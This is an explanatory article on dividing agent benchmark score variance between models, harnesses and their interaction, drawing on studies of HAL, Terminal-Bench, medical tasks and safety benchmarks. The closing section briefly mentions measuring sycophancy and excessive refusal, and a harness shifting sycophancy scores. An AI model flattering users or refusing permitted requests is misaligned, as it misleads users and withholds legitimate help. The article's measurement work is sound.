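Tuning a harness to a benchmark also raises scores, but some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks. Ursekar and colleagues had models revise a basic harness using one set of tasks, choose between versions using a second, and take a final test on a third. The final score was usually lower than the best selection score. The harnesses may have become too specialised, or the final tasks may have been harder, but either way a developer who reported the selection score would have overstated the result.

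Picking the best of many results also inflates scores, as with the best-of-16 scoring on RE-Bench. A typical search by Lee and colleagues' system tries about 60 harnesses. If all 60 had the same true score and the measurements had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest measured score would be about 4.6 points too high. Rerunning the winner would remove this error, but not any advantage from having tuned it to those tasks. For a similar reason, the range of scores on a leaderboard tends to grow as more teams submit entries.

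### Removing obstacles and adding ability

A harness can lower a model's score by preventing the model from acting on what it knows. The bare adapter in Claw-SWE-Bench did this, and OpenCode apparently did too when it failed to continue Qwen's truncated answers. Fixing such a fault gives a one-time gain. A harness can also help a model do things it couldn't reliably do with basic tools alone, for example by finding relevant information, checking its work or choosing between several attempts. Gains of this kind have no obvious limit.

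A simple harness that works properly helps to tell the two apart. If a more elaborate harness beats it on new tasks with the same budget, the elaborate one has probably added ability. By this standard, the evidence that elaborate harnesses add bug-fixing ability is weak, because Claude Code did no better on average than mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han also cite a study of individual components, in which capable models did just as well on SWE-bench Verified with only a shell, at lower cost.

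Lee and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. Their system designed a way to look up solved examples while a model works on olympiad mathematics. They chose the design using one small model, then tested it on 200 new problems with that model and four others. Accuracy rose for all five, by 4.7 points on average. But an ordinary keyword search over the same examples raised it by 3.4 points, so the system's design added only 1.3 points over a standard method.

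Ursekar and colleagues had models revise harnesses, with mixed results. On OfficeQA, the largest average improvement raised the score on unseen tasks from 34% to about 76%, slightly above the best stock harness's 73%. On Terminal-Bench, the largest average improvement raised it from 24% to about 46%, well below OpenCode's 61%. Because the starting harnesses were deliberately basic, most of these gains only brought them closer to what existing software could already do.

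Some improvements don't fit into either category. Condensing a long history removes an obstacle, because the run can continue after the context window fills up, but it may also add ability if the summary helps the model keep track of the work. Harnesses that make several attempts and choose one, as Triframe does with each action, can produce better results from the same weights. However, they also use more computation, and a simple harness with the same budget might do just as well.

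## How to divide score variation between model, harness and their interaction

The 27-point gap between OpenClaw and GenericAgent with Qwen 3.6-flash describes one model, two harnesses and one set of tasks. To compare the influence of models and harnesses more generally, researchers run several models in several harnesses and divide the variation in scores by source. The idea comes from genetics, where by 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher was assigning percentages of the variance in a population to separate causes. Lancelot Hogben later added a source of variation that arises when heredity and environment combine, according to *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*. The same arithmetic works when models replace genes and harnesses replace environments.

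### The decomposition

Suppose every model runs in every harness several times on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues write the average score from one run through the tasks as

y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

- μ is the overall mean.
- α_m is the model effect, the distance between model m's average over all harnesses and μ.
- β_h is the harness effect, the distance between harness h's average over all models and μ.
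- γ_mh is the interaction, the pair's average score minus (μ + α_m + β_h). It is positive when a model does better in a harness than the two separate effects predict.
- ε is the distance between one run and its pair's average.

To compare the four sources, researchers square each term and add up the squares over all runs. If every pair has the same number of runs, the design is balanced and the cross terms cancel, which leaves

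SS_total = SS_model + SS_harness + SS_interaction + SS_runs

where SS stands for "sum of squares". Dividing each part by the total gives its share of the variance.

The invented scores below have no random variation, so SS_runs is zero.

| Model | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 45 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 60 | +5 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | +5 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 55 | |
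| Harness effect | −5 | +5 | | |

Model A scores exactly what the separate effects predict, since 55 − 10 − 5 = 40 and 55 − 10 + 5 = 50. In harness 2, the separate effects predict 65 for both model B and model C. Model B scores 70, so its interaction is +5, and model C scores 60, so its interaction is −5. These signs are reversed in harness 1.

Each model effect applies to two scores, so SS_model = 2 × (100 + 25 + 25) = 300. Each harness effect applies to three, so SS_harness = 3 × (25 + 25) = 150. Four scores have an interaction effect of +5 or −5 points, so SS_interaction = 4 × 25 = 100. The total is 550, of which the model accounts for 55%, the harness for 27% and the interaction for 18%.

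The interaction accounts for the smallest share of the variation, but it matters a great deal when choosing between models B and C. Their averages are equal, but C leads by 10 points in harness 1 and B leads by 10 in harness 2.

With real agents, researchers can't separate the interaction from random error using a single run per pair, so the calculation counts error as interaction. If each score above had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the errors alone would add 18 to SS_interaction on average. Repeated runs let researchers estimate this error, and averaging the runs reduces it.

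### A share describes the sample

The shares can change completely when someone adds a model or a harness, even if every existing score stays the same:

| Models and harnesses in the table | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C in harnesses 1 and 2 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| The same, plus an older model that scores 10 and 20 | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| A, B and C, plus a faulty harness in which they score 20, 30 and 40 | 23% | 70% | 7% |

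In the second row, harness 2 is still 10 points better than harness 1 on average, and B and C still swap places. The harness share falls because the older model raises the total sum of squares from 550 to 3,000. In the third row, one bad harness raises the harness share. A grid that included the bare adapter from Claw-SWE-Bench would be a real example.

The biologist Richard Lewontin objected to researchers who treated heritability, the genetic share of the variance in a trait, as a measure of what causes the trait. *Diversity and its causes* quotes him as saying that the shares depend on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled". Similarly, a claim that the model explains 90% of agent performance depends on which models and harnesses were sampled, and the figure doesn't measure how much the model causes performance.

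Effects in points are more useful to someone deciding whether to switch harnesses. Adding the older model left the harness effects at −5 and +5. They too would change if the added model gained more or less from harness 2 than the others did, but they don't shrink just because the models vary more.

### Harness variance and model variance

Zhang and colleagues compare the two influences using variances. Harness variance, HV(m), is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, and model variance, MV(h), is the variance of scores across models in one harness. In the three-model example, HV is 25 for A, 100 for B and 0 for C, averaging about 42. MV is about 67 in both harnesses. The ratio of the averages, HV/MV, is 0.63, so changing the model affects scores more than changing the harness. Including the older model lowers the ratio to 0.11.

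Wang and colleagues proved that comparing these averages amounts to comparing only the main effects, meaning the model effects and the harness effects. For a fixed model, a score differs from the model's average by β_h + γ_mh. For a fixed harness, a score differs from the harness's average by α_m + γ_mh. Squaring and averaging over all N model-harness pairs, with one average score per pair, gives

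average HV = (SS_harness + SS_interaction)/N

average MV = (SS_model + SS_interaction)/N

The interaction adds the same amount to average HV and average MV, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, average HV is 250/6 and average MV is 400/6, and they differ only because harnesses contribute 150 and models contribute 300. Average HV is therefore larger than average MV only when the harness effects are larger than the model effects.

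The interaction pulls the ratio towards 1. If SS_harness is 40, SS_model is 10 and there is no interaction, the ratio is 4. An interaction of 100 is added to both terms, so the ratio becomes 140/110, or about 1.3. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that models and harnesses have similar effects, or that the best harness depends heavily on the model. Researchers need to report the interaction separately to distinguish these cases.

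### Reliability depends on what is being ranked

If a model works unusually well in one harness, a company choosing an agent to deploy benefits from that match. For a researcher comparing models, the match is a source of error, because the model's lead might disappear in another harness.

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed in the 1960s to assess the reliability of tests, handles both cases. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to agent leaderboards. For a set of models that all run on the same n_T tasks in the same n_H harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking is

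R_model = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MH/n_H + σ²_MTH/(n_T·n_H))

- σ²_M is the variance of the models' true averages over all tasks and harnesses of the kind tested. This is the signal.
- σ²_MT is the interaction between models and tasks. Some models happen to be good at particular tasks, and a larger set of tasks averages this out.
- σ²_MH is the interaction between models and harnesses. Only more harnesses can average it out.
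- σ²_MTH is everything else, including luck in individual runs. It shrinks with more tasks or more harnesses.

R_model runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and their true averages. It leaves out the harness effect because a harness that raises every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking. Leaving it out is valid only if all the models ran in the same harnesses. If each developer picks its own harness, a model can score higher just because its harness is better.

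For a ranking of agents, the harness effect and the model-harness interaction move to the signal:

R_agent = (σ²_M + σ²_H + σ²_MH) / (σ²_M + σ²_H + σ²_MH + (σ²_MT + σ²_HT + σ²_MTH)/n_T)

Here σ²_H is the variance of the harness effects, and σ²_HT is the variance of the interaction between harnesses and tasks. All the remaining error now shrinks as tasks are added.

As an invented example, let σ²_M = 0.6, σ²_H = 0.6, σ²_MH = 0.4, σ²_MT = 0.8, σ²_HT = 1.0 and σ²_MTH = 3.3. These are the results of different designs:

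| Design | R_model | R_agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 2 harnesses | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited tasks, 2 harnesses | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 50 tasks, 4 harnesses | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The first and third designs need the same 200 runs per model, but the third ranks models much more reliably. With two harnesses and unlimited tasks, R_model approaches σ²_M/(σ²_M + σ²_MH/n_H), which is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Adding tasks only gives a more precise estimate of how well each model does in those two harnesses, including any advantage that wouldn't carry over to a third harness. Hardy and colleagues found that this kind of ceiling limits most of the HAL benchmarks they analysed.

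Like R², reliability falls when the models are closer together. If their true averages were half as spread out, σ²_M would be 0.15 instead of 0.6, and the first design's R_model would drop from 0.73 to 0.40.

A reliable ranking doesn't guarantee reliable scores. *Beyond classical metrics*, a guide to the theory for physiological research, distinguishes relative from absolute consistency. Absolute consistency matters when a developer wants to know whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold. In that case, a harness effect that raises every model's score equally counts as error. Including the harness terms in the first design lowers its reliability from 0.73 to 0.53, before accounting for differences in task difficulty.

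All these formulas assume the tested harnesses are a random sample from a larger population. But researchers choose harnesses because they are popular, convenient or specialised for the benchmark, so R_model is best read as a guide to how well the ranking would hold up in similar harnesses.

### Obstacles in real data

The simple sums of squares require a score for every model-harness pair, and leaderboards rarely have them all. Suppose nobody had run B in harness 2 in the example above. B's average would fall from 60 to 50, 10 points behind C, and the average gap between the harnesses would shrink from 10 points to 5. A statistical fit can estimate the missing score from A and C, which gained 10 and 0 points from harness 2. Without an interaction term, the fit would add 5 to B's score in harness 1 and predict 55. The actual score was 70, and no analysis of the other five scores could have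 recovered it.

Hardy and colleagues deal with empty cells by fitting all the effects together to the pass or fail result of every run. Their method shrinks poorly supported effects towards zero and gives wide intervals where data are scarce, but it still needs models that ran in more than one harness. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, HAL has 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 model-harness pairs, so just one model ran in both. Nearly all the information about how the harness effect differs between models must therefore come from other benchmarks.

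The other benchmarks can help only if they share harnesses, but 11 of HAL's 13 harnesses are each used on only one benchmark. Researchers can't tell whether such a harness is good in general or merely suits that benchmark. One general-purpose harness is used on eight of the nine benchmarks, and a browser harness links the ninth to the others. Most of the remaining harnesses are specialised for one benchmark, so measuring the harness effect on a given benchmark largely means comparing a specialist harness with a generalist one.

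Having few harnesses makes estimates of their variation imprecise, even when the grid has no empty cells. HAL uses two or three per benchmark. With two randomly drawn harnesses, normally distributed effects and no measurement error, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of harness effects would run from about 0.45 to 32 times the observed value. Reliability estimates from small grids can be almost as uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models in four harnesses on four safety benchmarks and estimated a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The paper projects that eight harnesses and 12 benchmarks would raise the reliability only to 0.51.

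Researchers must also choose between raw percentages and log-odds, because an interaction on one scale can be absent on the other. A harness that adds 1 to every model's log-odds raises a 50% score to 73% but a 90% score only to 96%. In log-odds this is purely a harness effect, but in percentages it looks like an interaction, as if the harness suited the weaker model better. In the example, the older model and model A both gain 10 points from harness 2, so they show no interaction in percentages, but the older model's gain from 10% to 20% is twice as large in log-odds as A's gain from 40% to 50%.

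Hardy and colleagues use log-odds because they work better than percentages when many scores are close to 0% or 100%. A buyer who cares how many more tasks an agent will complete still needs percentages. Leaderboards also rank models by percentage, so Hardy and colleagues warn that their reliability estimates apply only approximately to published rankings.

Selection is harder to correct. Developers tend to publish their best result, and popular models attract more attempts, so if two models are equally good, the one that more teams have worked on can appear better. Selection also removes weak harnesses from the record, so the remaining entries may understate how much the choice of harness matters to an ordinary user. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their method alone doesn't correct for selective reporting.

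### The proposal to disclose the harness

Zhang and colleagues claim that, on long tasks, the harness often matters at least as much as the choice between comparable frontier models (the "Binding Constraint Thesis"). They therefore want evaluators to stop treating agent scores as properties of models.

Zhang and colleagues base their argument partly on control theory. Since the model depends on the harness for its context and memory, they attribute three things to the harness: whether a run keeps making progress, how quickly relevant information drops out of the context, and how many steps pass before the model learns of an error. They accept that a better model makes fewer errors, but argue that it doesn't recover from them any better, because recovery depends on the harness.

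That last step seems too strong. Two models that receive the same error message can respond to it very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 also did about as well in mini-SWE-agent, which offers little help, as in more elaborate harnesses. The control argument explains how a harness can hold a model back, but experiments are needed to determine whether harnesses or models vary more in practice.

For evidence, Zhang and colleagues point to SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Six leading models are within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points by moving from that harness to Claude Code. They also ran their own experiment with three models and three harness configurations on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal configuration keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one condenses the history,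 simplifies the tools and adds retries. The full one also checks the model's work at each step and can return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Average HV is 18.5 and average MV is 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. In a sum-of-squares decomposition of the individual runs, the harness accounts for 87% of the variance, the interaction for 9%, the model for 3% and differences between runs for 1%.

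The choice of models and harnesses made a result like this likely. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that scored within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard, and designed harnesses that ranged from almost no support to a great deal. They don't present 7.8 as a universal figure. The experiment is good evidence that a harness can matter more than the choice between similar models, but it can't show how often that happens with the harnesses people use.

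They also find that the order of the models changes in six of nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses. Three of the six changes depend on a half-point gap, or one success in 200 attempts, so the order is more stable than the count suggests.

The thesis is hard to test, partly because Zhang and colleagues state it in two ways. In one version, the harness and the interaction together account for more variance than the model. In the other, average HV exceeds average MV, a comparison that depends only on the main effects. If the model accounted for 45% of the variance, the harness for 30% and the interaction for 25%, the first version would be true and the second false. A defender could also answer any large gap between models by saying the models weren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent test of comparability, because harnesses also affect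 the leaderboards they would use to judge it. They also have no standard measure of how different two harnesses are.

Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the thesis being right. They ask evaluators to publish a "Harness Card" with each score, covering seven areas:

- **Execution:** the software environment, network access, and limits on time and steps.
- **Tools:** which tools the model has, how the harness describes them and how it reports errors.
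- **Context:** the size limit, and how the harness condenses or retrieves earlier material.
- **Scheduling:** the main loop, with its rules for retrying and stopping.
- **Observability:** which logs and records the harness keeps.
- **Verification:** any checks on the model's output before submission.
- **Governance:** permissions and points where a person must approve an action.

To compare models, evaluators would then run all of them in one disclosed harness or test several models in several harnesses. The smallest acceptable grid is two models by two harnesses, with the tasks, environment, grading and stopping rules held constant. Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to report HV for each model, MV for each harness, the ratio of their averages and the number of times two models swap ranks. They also suggest measuring how often agents recover from errors within a run and how much relevant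 information stays in the context, but haven't yet done so on their own grid.

The last statistic they request is partial eta squared, SS_interaction/(SS_interaction + SS_runs), which compares the interaction with random variation between runs. It is easy to misread as the interaction's share of the total variance. In their experiment that share is only 9%, but partial eta squared is about 0.92 because the totals from the two runs of each pair never differed by more than one task. Such close agreement is unusual, because the totals would typically differ by about two if a rerun changed the outcome of just five tasks in 100. Zhang and colleagues warn that the statistic tends to be too high in small grids and recommend giving an interval with it.

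The grid of 1,800 runs in this experiment cost only $216, though larger benchmarks and more expensive models would cost far more. A more serious objection to such grids than cost is that evaluators could agree on one standard harness instead. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid way to compare models, but point out that it would hide real improvements in harnesses and that the ranking would hold only for the chosen harness. They also acknowledge that disclosure does not stop a developer from trying many harnesses, publishing the one that most favours its model, and describing that harness accurately on the card.

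## What published decompositions found, and why they disagree

Studies that divide the variance in agent scores between models and harnesses seem to conflict. On medical tasks, about a quarter of the variance comes from the harness and from how well it suits particular models. In an analysis of the HAL leaderboard, harnesses explain more of the variance than models do, while in a study of safety benchmarks they explain only 0.5%. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared and how they measured variation.

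### A complete grid on medical tasks

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a grid with no empty cells. They ran five open-weight models, with 26 to 120 billion weights, in five harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. Every pair attempted the same 107 tasks three times, which makes 8,025 runs, each with a limit of one hour. The tasks cover four kinds of work:

- **MedTool (32 tasks):** choose the right clinical calculators for a patient and compute their values from a database.
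- **MedMemory (23 tasks):** answer a question about a patient whose history covers 70 to 100 consultations, too many to fit in the context window at once.
- **MedPlanning (28 tasks):** complete a long data workflow, such as finding every clinical trial that a patient is eligible for.
- **MedWeb (24 tasks):** work through hospital and insurance websites, for example to resolve a denied claim.

The table shows the percentage of the variance in average scores that comes from each source:

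| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Differences between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTool | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| MedMemory | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| MedPlanning | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| MedWeb | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

The harness matters most on MedMemory, where scores averaged over the five models range from 51% in ZeroClaw to 73% in Claude Code. Averaged over the five harnesses, scores range from 46% for GLM-4.7-Flash to 80% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

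The interaction figures include some chance variation, because three runs per pair don't average it out completely. In a grid of this size, chance should add about 16 units to the interaction for every 50 it adds to the differences between runs. That would explain about half of the average interaction and nearly all of it on MedPlanning, where even the best pair succeeded only 10% of the time. The headline result still holds after correcting for chance, with the harness and the interaction accounting for about 23% of the remaining variance.

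The grid is much less informative about which harness to use. Among the 20 combinations of five models and four kinds of task, only two have a leading harness whose margin over the runner-up is clearly larger than the choice of tasks could produce. In both, the leading harness is Claude Code and the model is GPT-OSS-120B.

### Missing answers and mismatched tools

On MedTool and MedMemory, the two kinds of task that ask for an answer, harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent gave one. Gemma4-26B gave an answer in 57% to 91% of MedMemory runs, depending on the harness. On the questions it answered in all five harnesses, its accuracy was 87% to 90% in each. The pattern was similar in most other cases, although the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash on MedMemory also varied widely between harnesses. The questions answered in every harness are probably easier than the rest, which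 would make the harnesses look more alike.

Running out of time was one reason agents failed to answer. With Qwen3.6-35B, ZeroClaw reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 MedTool runs, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced something the grader could score. As Wang and colleagues raised the cutoff from 15 minutes to an hour, the gap in MedTool answer rates shrank from 49 to 29 points, but the gap in scores stayed at 4 or 5 points. No pair averaged more than 16% on MedTool, so many of the extra answers were probably wrong.

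Grading rules also affect how large the harness effect appears. About one answer in six appeared only in the agent's final message, not in the file the task asked for, and Wang and colleagues accepted these answers. Grading only the files would have lowered Nemotron-3.5-30B's MedMemory scores from 55–71% to 20–43% and changed the ranking of some harnesses. The bare adapter in Claw-SWE-Bench lowered scores in a similar way.

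To test individual components, the team built a minimal harness called MH-Lab and removed one component at a time. The components were summaries of older history, a plan that the model sees at every turn, and a direct list of the available tools. Without the list, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a separate function. The table gives the full harness's scores in percent and the change in points after each removal:

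| Model | Version of MH-Lab | MedTool | MedMemory | MedPlanning | MedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Full harness | 10 | 88 | 12 | 44 |
| | No summaries | +1 | −12 | −4 | −39 |
| | No plan | −2 | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| | No direct tool list | 0 | −14 | +1 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Full harness | 14 | 72 | 6 | 18 |
| | No summaries | −1 | +6 | +2 | −17 |
| | No plan | −2 | −1 | +2 | −18 |
| | No direct tool list | −4 | −6 | −4 | −15 |

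Seven of the 24 changes have a 95% interval entirely below zero, four of them on MedWeb. None has an interval entirely above zero.

The logs help explain the losses. Without summaries, the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs. Without a plan, GPT-OSS-120B stopped after a median of 63 turns on MedWeb, instead of about 177. When both models had to search for tools, they often found the right one but then called it directly by name, which the harness rejected. On MedTool, this left Qwen's score unchanged but tripled its token use.

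The large effect of summaries doesn't explain the original grid. Wang and colleagues gave MH-Lab an input limit of about 65,000 tokens to make summaries necessary. In the five existing harnesses, which had larger context windows, summaries occurred in only 2 to 5% of runs. A component can therefore be essential for one combination of task and context window and make almost no difference in another.

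Removing the same obstacle can also help one model and not another. Hermes normally hides its browser tools behind a search function. When the team turned that function off, Qwen's success rate on 12 MedWeb tasks rose from 17% to 50%. GPT-OSS-120B used the browser in all 24 of its runs, up from three, but still completed none of the tasks. In a decomposition, this difference between the models appears as an interaction between model and harness.

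### The best harness and the best model on Terminal-Bench

*How good is your harness?*, a paper listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, estimates how much a developer would gain by choosing a better model or harness, which may matter more to them than shares of variance. It uses a statistical method to attribute the variation in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores to models and harnesses. It found that the gains from picking the best harness are comparable to those from picking the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

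A comparison of gains also depends on which models and harnesses are included. Adding weak models to the pool makes the gain from switching from an average model to the best one look larger, but doesn't change the gain from switching from the second-best. The result is still relevant to users of this benchmark, because its entries include many of the models and harnesses that people choose between. But it doesn't mean that a good harness can replace a good model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* rejects the view that harnesses alone explain the same leaderboard, because agents still need a model that is good at planning, coding and debugging.

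There may also be no single best harness for all models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports results for four models in four harnesses on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with four attempts per task. The two harnesses with the highest averages across models, Pi and OpenCode, were only 1.3 points apart. But MiniMax scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents, while DeepSeek had its best average score in DeepAgents.

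Changing the harness can also change which of two models does better. On Terminal-Bench 4, *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that a Claude model beat a GPT model in OpenHands, by 36 tasks to 31 out of 63, but trailed it in Pi. Using the developer's own harness didn't reliably help. Claude solved 31 tasks in Claude Code, five fewer than in OpenHands, and GPT solved 35 in Codex, three fewer than in Pi. Gaps of three to five tasks could easily be luck, and on the study's other two sets of tasks Claude did best in Claude Code. The results are therefore better evidence against a large, general advantage for developers' own harnesses than for any particular ranking.

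Time limits can create a large harness effect. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so Terminus 2 was mainly slower rather than less capable. A decomposition would attribute up to 30 points to the harness under the tight limit and almost none under the generous one.

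### Comparing agents at the same price

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached the strongest conclusion in favour of harnesses in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). They used HAL results for 18 models on benchmarks of coding, web use, science and customer service. They began with a regression that has no term for the model or the harness:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b·ln(price) + c_k + error

- y is the agent's accuracy, and price is the cost of running the benchmark.
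- a and b are fitted constants.
- c_k is an adjustment for benchmark k, since some benchmarks are harder than others.

This regression had an adjusted R² of 0.519. (Adjusted R² penalizes extra terms, which would otherwise always improve the fit.) Gundlach and colleagues then fitted it twice more, once with a separate effect for each model and once with a separate effect for each harness. The harness effects improved the fit more. When they added both sets, one after the other, the results were similar in either order.

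Most HAL harnesses run on only one benchmark, so in a simple regression a harness could look good just because its benchmark is easy. The analysis therefore included benchmark adjustments from the start. Even with those adjustments, this specialisation lets the regression fit a separate harness effect on almost every benchmark, while each model gets only one effect across all benchmarks. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at web research, the regression treats the difference as error, not as a model effect.

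The price term also makes harnesses look more important relative to models. Stronger models often cost more, so price can absorb some of the difference between models before any of it is attributed to the models themselves. Price also turns a difference in cost between harnesses into a difference in performance. Suppose a tenfold higher price usually goes with an increase of 1 in log-odds, and two harnesses both solve half the tasks but one costs 40 times as much. After the adjustment for price, they are 1.6 apart in log-odds, the same as the gap between 50% and 83%. Vats and Golev reported a gap of about 40 times in token use between harnesses with similar solve rates.

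Controlling for price makes sense for someone who wants the best results on a fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching harness could sometimes give the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls about tenfold each year, so such a switch saves as much as roughly two years of falling prices. But the regression doesn't show that harnesses affect accuracy more than models do when cost is no concern.

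Harness quality also affects the results. Many of the HAL comparisons pair a specialist harness with HAL's generalist one, in which the model acts by writing Python code. Zhang and colleagues point out that on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% in the generalist harness and 68% in SWE-agent, while GPT-5 scored 12% and 46%. More recent harnesses usually score within a few points of each other on this kind of work, so the generalist harness probably lowered these models' scores. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this baseline.

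*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper fits an effect for each model, an effect for each harness and a difficulty for each benchmark. The gap between the best and worst model effects is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness effects.

The Harbor-Index regression estimates a single effect for each harness, averaged across all the benchmarks. A harness that helps with coding and hurts with research could therefore have an effect near zero, even if the choice of harness matters a great deal on both. The regression also has no interaction term between model and harness, so a harness that suits only some of the models shows little effect. The HAL regression lets harness effects differ by benchmark. This difference could account for much of the disagreement, although the two datasets also contain different models and harnesses.

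### Rankings of models and rankings of agents

Hardy and colleagues reanalysed HAL in October 2026, without controlling for price. Their data cover 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks, nine from HAL and 13 from Harbor-Index. For the nine HAL benchmarks, they separately estimated how reliably the scores rank agents and models.

Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for the agent rankings and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the model rankings. The order of the tested agents is therefore trustworthy, but on some benchmarks the same data are little help in predicting which model would be better in a new harness. Unlimited additional tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

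Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses would agree about the models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. If scores are normally distributed, two harnesses would put a random pair of models in the same order about 55% of the time on Online Mind2Web and 82% on CORE-Bench Hard. The Online Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) because HAL has only two harnesses on that benchmark.

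Gundlach and colleagues found a negative rank correlation between CORE-Agent and Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, although Hardy and colleagues found their highest agreement on the same benchmark. The results probably differ because they cover different ranges of models. The Claude Code results appear to cover only Claude models, whereas Hardy and colleagues' estimate draws on 34 models, including much weaker ones. Scores from two harnesses can both separate strong models from weak ones and still put the strongest few in a different order.

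Hardy and colleagues found no evidence in the pooled HAL data that either models or harnesses have the larger average effect, and put the probability that models vary more at about 50%. This weakens the claim that harnesses matter more than models, because a different method gave a different answer for largely the same leaderboard. Harnesses did seem to have more influence than models on which tasks an agent solves, with a probability of 84%, so two harnesses with the same overall score may succeed on quite different tasks.

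The analysis also produced an estimate of each model's general ability as an agent, after allowing for the benchmarks and harnesses it ran with. Hardy and colleagues compared these estimates with scores on four outside benchmarks. Where an outside benchmark overlapped with one in HAL, they first removed the HAL version. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

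| Outside benchmark | Models | τ, plain average of HAL scores | τ, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| Average | | 0.463 | 0.789 |

On average, the estimates ordered about 89% of model pairs correctly, compared with 73% for the plain average. This suggests that models have some agent ability that carries over to new tasks and harnesses. But three of the comparisons involve only six or seven models, and the interval for the improvement reaches or crosses zero on all four benchmarks.

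The comparison also doesn't show that accounting for harnesses caused the improvement. Most HAL models did not run on every benchmark, so a model's plain average can be lower just because it ran on harder ones. Correcting for benchmark difficulty alone might have produced much of the improvement.

Testing on more kinds of task helps as well. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same total number of tasks, a model ranking would have a reliability of about 0.44 on one benchmark and 0.75 across all nine. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The projection assumes that new tasks and harnesses resemble those in HAL.

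### A tiny share of variance on safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* appears to show that harnesses have little effect on scores. Its main experiment tested six leading models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses, which produced 60,112 scored responses. The harness explained 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of benchmark 15.1%.

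Two of the three harnesses, ReAct and a multi-agent harness, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that the study had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate model calls answer them, and combines the answers. The splitting usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the separate calls didn't see them. Changing the format alone from multiple choice to open-ended moved scores by 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, so the drop may be due more to the change in format than to less safe behaviour.

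A 7-point effect can produce such a small share because the study divides the variance of individual responses. Each response either passes or fails, so most of the variance comes from differences between questions and from luck. If about three-quarters of all responses pass, four setups with effects of 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points account for just under 0.5% of the variance, in line with the published share.

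On MedMemory, the harness accounts for 25% of the variance in average scores but less than 3% of the variance in whether individual runs succeed. Both figures come from the same harness effects, with 22 points between the best and worst harnesses. Comparing 25% from one study with 0.5% from the other would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the harnesses differed.

The average also hides changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A small main effect therefore doesn't mean a developer can test a model without its harness. But the benchmark questions don't require many steps of tool use, so the study provides little evidence about harness effects on agent tasks.

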